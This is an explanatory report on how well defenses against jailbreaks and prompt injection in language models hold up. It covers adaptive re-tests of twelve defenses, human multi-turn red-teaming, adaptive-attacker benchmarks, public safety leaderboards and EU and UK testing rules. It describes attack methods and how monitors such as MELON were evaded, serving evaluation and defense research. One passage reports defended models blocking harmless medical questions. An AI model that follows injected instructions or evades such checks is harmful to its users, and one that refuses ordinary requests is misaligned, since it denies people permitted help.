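Circuit breakers were one of twelve defenses tested in that study, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (the trained attacker described above), a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and attacks written by people.

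| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Safety training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Safety training | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Safety training | Search | 96% |
| RPO | Added instructions | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Search | Over 95% |
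| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Search | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, which was necessary because automated attackers sometimes raise their score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker learned a trick that scored highly but revealed nothing about the defense.

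Three of the twelve are training methods. Two of them, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions injected into the data it processes. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent uses tools for a user. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a fixed attack they chose and 96% with their search, which could query the model up to 800 times per task.

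Their results also include the model that Meta SecAlign started from, Llama 3.3 70B, under the same two attacks:

| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The training method's lead shrank from 30 points to 4. That remaining lead is about three of the 80 test cases, which could be chance. But the trained model typically took more than twice as many queries to break. That may help a company that can spot and block a user after 20 suspicious attempts, though it makes very little difference against an attacker with a copy of the model. Most re-tests do not report effort in this way. Nasr and colleagues say they studied only whether each defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

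They blame the failure of the three training methods on the training data. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, and that image research found real robustness only in methods that generate new attacks during training. This explanation fits circuit breakers less well than the other two methods, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text rather than attacks. Circuit breakers may fail for another reason, such as harmful answers whose activations differ from those in the training set. The twelve defenses also don't include LAT or R2D2, so the study offers no evidence on whether generating attacks during training would have worked better.

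The success rates in the table should not be read as a ranking. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test, so they warn that "the robustness numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses". Success against StruQ means making a model print a fixed phrase, while success against circuit breakers means getting a harmful answer. The attacks also differ. PIGuard has the lowest success rate in the table, but it faced a search-based attack rather than the trained attacker that succeeded against circuit breakers every time.

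### What knowledge of the defense adds

One of the twelve cases isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge. MELON protects an agent by running it twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions behind them must have come from the material it was reading, so MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with two searches, one given no information about the defense and the other given full details of the paper and the implementation. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without that information and 95% of the time with it.

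With 80 cases, the 19-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so knowledge of the defense clearly helped. Searching helped more, since a search without any knowledge of MELON added 53 points to the fixed attack's 23% success rate on the same model with the same defense. The uninformed search tried so many attacks that it found ones that worked in the first run and left no trace in the second. This is one defense on one model, and a defense with a less common weakness could depend much more on secrecy.

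What the attacker knows can also change which defense seems better. On the same model, the search succeeded in 82% of cases against Model Armor, Google's commercial filter. Against MELON, it succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker was uninformed and 95% when the attacker was informed, which puts MELON slightly ahead of Model Armor in the first case and well behind it in the second. The first gap is small enough to be chance, so this isn't a firm reversal, but it shows how much briefing the attacker on only one defense can affect a comparison.

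### People and automated search in one contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for agents, watched the agents' reasoning and actions, and revised their text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

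In this comparison, up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and one success among them counted as a success for the group, while the automated search got a single run of up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results vary a lot. The search did well compared with individual participants. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two.

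For a developer, the crowd is still the relevant comparison, since a popular product faces many attackers at once and the successful ones can share their prompts. But the contest can't rank the defenses by success rate, because the rate was 100% against all of them.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded differs between defenses, but these figures can be misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. On five of the six models in that comparison, the rate was higher with the filter. A filter that only blocks text can't make a given attack more likely to work, so the difference must come from who took part and what they submitted. The prize rules probably contributed, because shorter attacks earned more, which gave participants a reason to submit many trimmed versions of an attack that worked.

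### Human attackers in longer conversations

In an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues compared professional testers with six automated attacks and included more training methods. They tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 requests from HarmBench. One version used circuit breakers and another used LAT. The third used DERTA, which extends refusal training to later points in an answer so that a model can still refuse after it has begun to comply. The fourth was Cygnet, a closed model in which Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations.

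The testers had only a chat window, without access to output scores or weights, and could hold a conversation of any length. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third tried when a reviewer rejected a claimed success. The automated attacks, two of which were white-box, each used a single message.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | People |
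|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The three open defenses rank in the same order in every column, but the automated attacks had not clearly established that order. Circuit breakers and LAT are 1.7 points apart in the middle column, with a margin of error of about 5. Of the six individual attacks, three succeeded less often against LAT, two succeeded less often against circuit breakers, and one did equally well against both. The human testers separated the two methods by almost 24 points, with a margin of about 8. Here a stronger attacker revealed a difference that weaker attackers had missed, whereas in many other tests strong attacks have erased differences. LAT's lead over DERTA shrank at the same time, from 58 points to 12.5.

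Cygnet is the exception, ranking first under automated attacks but nearly 19 points behind circuit breakers under human ones. However, Li and colleagues took its automated results from the paper by Zou and colleagues, whose set-up may have differed, and they warn against comparing those figures directly with the human ones. People still broke the supposedly near-perfect model on 70.4% of requests, a result that doesn't depend on that comparison. This figure excludes 17 more requests that testers broke only after setting off Cygnet's own alarm, which would have ended the conversation in the public chat window.

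Among the open defenses, circuit breakers had the lowest attack success rate, but LAT looks hardest to break when measured by time. Successful attacks took an average of 17.3 minutes on LAT, 13.9 on circuit breakers and 12.6 on DERTA. These averages cover only attacks that succeeded within the time limit, so they are weak evidence of how much the success rates would have risen with another hour.

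The testers' experience also varied between defenses. Li and colleagues used at least six people on each, but not always the same people. The testers' comments suggest that they worked on circuit breakers early and on LAT after Cygnet. One describes a trick for LAT that he or she hadn't thought of when attacking Cygnet. Attacks on LAT could therefore have succeeded more often partly because the testers had more practice. The margin of 8 points doesn't account for this.

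The same comments raise doubts about how useful the defended models are. Zou and colleagues had reported almost no loss on standard tests when they added circuit breakers to Llama 3, but several testers found the defended models frustrating, and one complained that ordinary medical questions made the circuit-broken model produce gibberish. A defense that also blocks harmless conversation is harder to attack, so part of its lead may come from making the model less useful to ordinary users.

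Human testers also got past unlearning. Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to Llama 3 8B and turned 43 biosecurity questions from the WMDP test into open-ended questions. The best single automated attack recovered 11.6% of the answers, and all six together recovered 25.6%. Human testers with no technical background in biosecurity recovered 51.2% in 240 hours total. They had no time limit per question, so this figure isn't comparable with the 51.7% for circuit breakers.

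More than nine in ten of the successful conversations on HarmBench requests took several turns. One automated attack already used several turns, escalating gradually over a conversation, but Li and colleagues left it out because its developers had not yet released the code. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines this attack and cites earlier work in which it was highly effective even against circuit breakers.

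### Attackers that learn over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much an automated attacker gains by learning from its failures. Three commercial models attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an expense reviewer to approve a false claim. After each failed attempt, the attacking model saw the reply and tried again, up to 15 times. The defending model started fresh each time, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

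| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing to rank. More attempts alone might explain the increase, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without this memory won none. Both groups had 15 attempts, so adaptation accounts for the difference.

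When replayed, successful attack sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the original model, but in only 11.8% against the other two. An evaluator who collected attacks on one of these models and reused them on all three would therefore make the other two look nearly six times as safe as the first. Transfer also depends on which model the sequences were made for. Sequences made for GPT-5.4 broke Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences made for Gemini broke GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

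The benchmark compares whole commercial models, so it can't rank training methods, and Jain and colleagues warn against using it to rank models in general. In one scenario, the model had to protect a password left over from an earlier user. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another, the attacker forged an official-looking instruction to accept a scientific paper. Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude in none. The overall order therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains.

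The ranking also depends on the scoring rule and the attacker. Under the main rule, Claude has a slightly lower failure rate than GPT-5.4. A broader rule, which counts a secret wherever it appears in the output, gives failure rates of 15.2% for Claude and 10.8% for GPT-5.4 on the same transcripts. Either gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed in 7 of 105 contests when GPT-5.4 attacked, but when Gemini attacked, GPT-5.4 failed in 7 and Gemini in 24.

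When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attack success rate in three scenarios fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. Memory on the attacker's side had the opposite effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, most successful attacks needed a continuing conversation. The defending model's memory helps an attacker who builds up to a request gradually, but it gives the model more chances to notice an attacker who keeps trying new approaches to the same goal.

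Automated attackers are also starting to change their methods, not just their prompts. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defense.

### What a successful break proves

A successful attack proves that a particular trained model can fail under particular limits. If the developers claimed robustness under those limits, they were wrong, however many other attacks the model resists. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a failed attack can never prove a defense is robust, so testers should try as hard as they can to break it and report if they fail.

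Breaking a method gives only limited evidence about its rank. If testers break method A on every request and method B on 30%, under the same limits, A can't be safer than B in the worst case. But B may be just as weak, since 30% is only a lower bound on its worst-case failure rate. The result also applies to only one trained model, and the same method might do better with other training data. A broken method may also still work against attackers with less time or skill. For example, circuit breakers stopped most of the standard attacks in every re-test that included them. In the study by Li and colleagues, the standard text search succeeded on 2.9% of requests, close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues had originally reported.

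Unequal effort makes the problem worse. Imagine two defenses that are equally weak, and suppose each new idea for an attack has a 30% chance of breaking either one completely. Testers try five ideas on A and one on B. The chance that at least one idea breaks A is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%,$$

compared with 30% for B. The chance that A breaks and B survives is about 58%, while the reverse happens only 5% of the time. More often than not, the test would declare B the better of two identical defenses.

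The effort researchers put into attacking a defense varies for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for releasing their code and models, which made the re-test much easier. A developer who keeps a model private will face fewer such tests, and the model's published attack success rate may stay low for that reason alone. Lesser-known defenses also face fewer tests, because researchers prefer to break well-known ones. Attack budgets differ too. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one conversational attack may beat another simply because it uses more attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, concludes that the evidence supports no universal ranking of defenses, because researchers test each one with different access and different attack budgets.

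Giving the attacker the same number of attempts against every method removes one of these differences. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) did this with up to 7,200 random variations of each request. On Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded least often against the paper's own method at every budget, and the method cut the success rate at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 12% for the same method, 10% for LAT and 8% for DeepRefusal. The ranking therefore changed with the base model, though the gaps on Gemma are small and may be due to chance. The attack was a public one that nobody had adapted to any of the methods. Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee an equally hard test, because a standard attack may happen to be better suited to one defense than another.

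## Public rankings of deployed models

People who choose a model for their company or their own use usually can't choose how its developer trained it, but several public rankings now compare how well the finished products resist misuse. Three that appeared in 2026 have very different designs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published its Safety Index the same day.

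| | AI Security Leaderboard | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Whether each attempt worked | In the contests that supply the attacks, the replies but not the model's name | Common techniques, nothing particular to one model |
| Does the attack adapt? | No, the attacker picks from a pool of fixed attacks | People adapted it to the models in the contest | Probably not |
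| Budget | 1,500 attacks per model | One attempt | A fixed set of tests |
| Unit | Dollars to find one reliable attack | Chance of a break within one attempt | Score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

### What the units measure

FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. They first tested each combination on eight requests per area. They tested those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half on the full set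 of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The expert made both weaker models look much worse but didn't change their order. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro with random search and 1.7 times as many with the expert's combinations.

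The $58 and $278 are averages over all the universal jailbreaks that the random search found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one. This estimate counts near-duplicates as a single discovery and includes about a hundred requests to confirm that the attack is reliable. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The claim that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the averages.

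Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they rank the areas differently. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area, cyberattacks. Under the second measure, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four areas where the search succeeded, and chemistry is the cheapest. Both measures count only what the attacker pays to use the model. An attacker who had to build the toolkit, or replace accounts that the company had closed, would pay more.

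The figure of $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If *p* is the share of random combinations that work, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the true share is probably no higher than that, and an attacker drawing at random would need more than 300 combinations on average. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who searches in another way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them against every model would cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which makes the test least informative about the top two.

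Results from human experts are another reason for caution. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies from the UK AI Security Institute, measures attacks in expert time rather than money. The institute's attackers broke every system they tested, in times ranging from minutes to hours. In one case, getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes.

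In biology, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the leaderboard doesn't rank them in that domain. This may be partly because the automated judge missed successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels, it had missed a third of the true successes in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

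Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models and use both single messages and longer conversations. In the chemical test, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The three models ranked in the same order in the biological test, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon in the chemical test, and about 50 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

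Real attempts rarely follow that rule, and since success rates can cross as attempts increase, the order after one attempt may not hold after fifty. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes and has no connection with Gray Swan's contests, ranked 15 open-weight models by giving each one 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations and running each request five times. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once in five runs on 68.3% of requests. Independent runs with equal chances of success would have raised the second figure to about 95%, so some requests evidently succeed nearly every time and others hardly ever.

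Conversation length also matters. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026), a study of 15 closed models, recommends a manual review of any model for which attack success rates differ by more than 15 points between single messages and longer conversations. FAR.AI's attacks can include follow-up messages, but the wording is fixed in advance, so the attacker can't adapt them to the model's replies.

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests of the same type, with refusals weighted more heavily. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common adversarial techniques, and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

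The choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. In an invented example, one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 98%. If the refusal rate on harmful requests counts for 70% of a weighted average, the first model scores 90.3 and the second 92.4. If it counts for 80%, the first scores 93.2 and the second 91.6. With the lower weight, the second model ranks first even though harmful requests succeed ten times as often. That may be a sensible choice for a company that wants a useful assistant and expects few attackers, but someone worried about attackers should look at the refusal rates separately.

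### An old attack on a new model

Fixed attacks can look like a weak test, since companies can block the ones that become well known. In May 2026, FAR.AI showed that this doesn't always happen. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, through the developer's own online service. The model blocked every harmful request that they made directly. They then tried three attacks:

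| Attack | What the attacker could change | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attack on the previous model, reused unchanged | The prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New attack | The prompt and the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New attack | The prompt, the system prompt and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first is a transferred attack, which somebody had made for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. It required the least access and time and worked at least as well as the others, so an attacker who had never studied the new model would have done as well as one who spent two and a half hours on it. The model's answers were also useful, because it kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack.

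DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much safer against other transferred attacks. The cloud company Ubicloud tested it with older attack methods from JailbreakBench and gave it a jailbreak score of 93.5 out of 100, which suggested that it would stop most attacks. It ranked last of the four models tested, so the order may well have been right. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied at 100, which means only that the attacks were too weak to tell them apart.

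An attack developed against a model's immediate predecessor may work especially well, since developers often reuse data and training from one version to the next. Once the attack is public, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

### Where the rankings overlap

Two rankings can be compared only on the model versions they share. FAR.AI's July report covers only seven models: the four in the table above and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. That is too few for a useful comparison with either of the December rankings. Gray Swan's newest featured models are all from November, so its headline results share no versions with FAR.AI's. Even if another ranking included all four of FAR.AI's main models, agreement on the top two would be weak evidence, because a random order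 would produce it one time in six.

Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis would be a better pair to compare, since each covers more than fifty models. The comparison would have to use refusal rates rather than the combined Safety Index scores, because Gray Swan's chance of a break doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

A fourth ranking includes at least three of the model versions in FAR.AI's. F5 Labs, part of the security vendor F5, publishes a monthly security score called CASI, on which safer models score higher. The August scores come from F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*.

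| Version | FAR.AI, June and July | F5 Labs, August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreaks | About 98 |
| Grok 4.3 | Fewer than Grok 4.5 under random search | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 under random search | 45.20 |

The two rankings put the three models in the same order, although this would happen by chance one time in six. The order also depends on the month. In July, F5 Labs scored Grok 4.3 at only 16.25, well below Grok 4.5's score in August. A change of 54 points in a month is too large to be ordinary noise, so the test or the hosted product had probably changed. FAR.AI's results for the two Grok versions also vary by area. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four areas.

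A developer's position in these rankings can change quickly from one version to the next. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's July test and Gray Swan's November results. But a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High in third place with 93.31, only two version numbers after Grok 4.5 came last, so the July results are of little use to someone deciding whether to use a current Grok model.

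The December rankings were changing within days of their launch. Gray Swan added results on December 2, and Artificial Analysis keeps a live table separate from its launch article. Arena calls its ranking a preview and plans to test closed models next.

### Who runs the rankings

All three organizations have ties to companies whose models they rank. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that it tests models before release for many leading developers. According to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it found serious flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. Those two companies also developed the two models that withstood the attacks in July.

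This doesn't show that FAR.AI favored anyone, and fixing flaws is the purpose of such tests. More likely, these companies have had more practice against FAR.AI's kind of attack than their competitors have, so their products might do better on this leaderboard than against equally skilled attackers who use other methods. R2D2 similarly did best against the attack it was trained on.

Gray Swan has a more direct commercial interest. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which pay for help testing their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both Gray Swan and FAR.AI among one developer's outside testers,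 so the two rankings aren't fully independent of each other.

Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and industry partners helped identify which harms to test first. The partners include model developers, such as AI21 and NAVER, as well as Cisco and Gray Swan, which publish their own rankings. A developer that helps choose the tests can steer them toward harms its models already handle well, even if it can't influence the scores.

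Outsiders can check some of these rankings. Artificial Analysis relies mostly on public tests, which anyone can repeat but developers can also train on. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't repeat its tests.

### Why a product's rank can't credit a training method

A hosted model usually has several protections besides its safety training. One filter may screen the request and another the answer, and a monitor may read the model's reasoning or internal activations. The company may also check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. FAR.AI attacked the models through each company's API, so its attacks had to get past whatever protections applied to ordinary requests there. A failed attack doesn't show which protection stopped it.

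Suppose that an attack gets past a model's safety training with probability $t$, and that the filters then miss the harmful answer with probability $f$. The attack succeeds against the whole product with probability

$$t \times f.$$

Suppose the first product has $t = 60\%$ and $f = 2\%$, and the second has $t = 10\%$ and $f = 30\%$. Their attack success rates are 1.2% and 3%, so the first product ranks higher even though its safety training fails six times as often. A customer of the hosted service should still prefer the first product. But a developer who copied its training method without the filters would be making a serious mistake, because attacks would then succeed about 60% of the time.

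FAR.AI also points to the filters in explaining its results. Timm and colleagues write that the strongest safeguards appear to come from more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic introduced classifiers that screen requests and answers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent two months later. This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it because FAR.AI didn't test the same models with the layers switched off.

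Artificial Analysis ranks closed and open-weight models in one table. It tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But when a closed model ranks above an open-weight one, the reason may be its filters, its training or both.

Account checks are even harder to include. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and an ordinary customer who sent that many attacks might lose the account early on. A product with weak training but close monitoring could therefore be harder for that customer to misuse than its rank suggests. A leaderboard could report how many attempts an unknown customer can make before the company steps in, but none of the three uses that measure.

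Removing every outside layer would still not be enough to rank training methods, because Arena's open-weight models come from developers who used different base models and data. Inkling 2 Small, the least compliant of these models, obeyed dangerous requests in 3.6% of runs, compared with 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the developers had applied their safety training methods to the same base model, either method could have done better.

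Gray Swan's December 2 update comes closer to such a test. It added results on hidden instructions for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled Cygnet, the name of Gray Swan's own defense. Comparing this version with the ordinary Nemotron would hold the base model fixed and show what Cygnet adds. The comparison would be more convincing if another group designed the attacks, since Gray Swan would be testing its own defense.

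## What labs and regulators ask for now

Laws, codes and official guidance on adversarial testing deal mainly with whether a particular model is safe enough to release, a question public rankings don't settle. Most let the developer choose which attacker to assume, and none sets a test for the claim that one training method is more robust than another.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art (the article's text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). They must also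 conduct and document adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find and reduce its risks.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to request information, demand access to models or recall them. *Recital 114*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces an explanatory note to the Act, under which developers should test a model, particularly before they first put it on the market.

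The article doesn't specify the attacker's level of access, the attack budget or the success rate that would count as failure. A developer who ran a list of old jailbreak prompts and kept good records would have done adversarial testing of a kind. Such testing probably falls short of the state of the art, since Nasr and colleagues often broke defenses that had passed it, but the article doesn't settle the question.

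Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, following a European standard once one exists, or persuading the Commission that some other approach is adequate. The code contains most of the detail.

### The attacker in the EU's Code of Practice

The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* dates from July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed in 2025. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers covered by Article 55 of the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

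Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. They must take into account how they release the model, and this could change which training method is better. For example, evidence from Che and colleagues suggests that representation rerouting suits a hosted model that users can't fine-tune much better than one that anyone can download.

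Under the Code, each developer defines the attacker in its own risk scenarios. For every serious risk, the developer describes how somebody could use the model to cause harm, then tests the model with at least as much skill as the people in the scenario would have. A developer worried about a lone amateur can therefore use a less skilled tester than one worried about an organized group. Both could follow the Code and report a success rate of 5%, but the figures would not be comparable.

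The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" for testing safeguards, and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. It doesn't mention adaptive attacks by name, but researchers have for years treated them as the proper test of a defense, so there is a good argument that signatories must use them. A developer could reply that the Code ties the depth of testing to how much the release decision depends on the safeguard. If a model couldn't help much with a biological weapon even without safeguards, there is less reason to spend weeks attacking its refusals on that subject.

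Testers get more generous terms than most academic researchers. Where appropriate, they can see activations, gradients and output scores, and use a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also get information such as the model's system prompt and relevant training data. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis as well as the attacks, which is about 160 working hours for one person. A single pass of the human test by Li and colleagues, with 240 requests and up to 30 minutes for each, could take 120 hours for one defense. The suggested period is therefore reasonable for testing one model, but far too short for one person to compare four training methods this way.

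A tester can have more access than the attacker. A tester with full access to a hosted model's activations may be able to break it when an ordinary customer can't. The extra access helps the tester find weaknesses that a customer might eventually find by other means, and the Code requires a safety margin for tests that miss something. But the resulting success rate applies to an attacker with more access than the one in the scenario, and anyone quoting it should say so.

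The Code defines an attacker's resources concretely only in its rules against theft of the model's weights. Signatories must protect against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code has no equivalent definition for people who try to jailbreak the model. The difference is understandable, since jailbreakers range from teenagers to states, but the theft rules show that the drafters were able to define an attacker in terms of people, time and money.

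### Outside testers and what the AI Office learns

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model. This doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer can't find a qualified tester despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

Independence means the tester has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code doesn't specify how much of a tester's revenue can come from one developer before the tester counts as dependent. This matters for companies such as Gray Swan, which publicly ranks models and also tests them for their developers. A firm with many customers may not depend on any one of them, but it could still hesitate to embarrass a large one.

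After release, developers give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of their model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on these evaluators' tests without permission. This helps keep the tests useful, because a model trained on them could score misleadingly well, as R2D2 did against the attack used in its training. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

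Developers give much of the information needed to judge a success rate to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before release, they send it a report on how they ran each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what access and other resources the testers had. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would let it check whether a judge had mistaken gibberish for compliance or missed harmful answers, something outsiders can't do if they see only a published summary.

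The Code has also become a standard for judging companies that may never have signed it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with the Code's rules on outside testing.

### Guidance from the UK and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute published its voluntary *Principles for safeguard evaluation* before it changed its name in February 2025. The institute recommends that developers first specify what their safeguards must achieve and, ideally, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. Developers then list their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular re-tests and decide whether all of this is sufficient.

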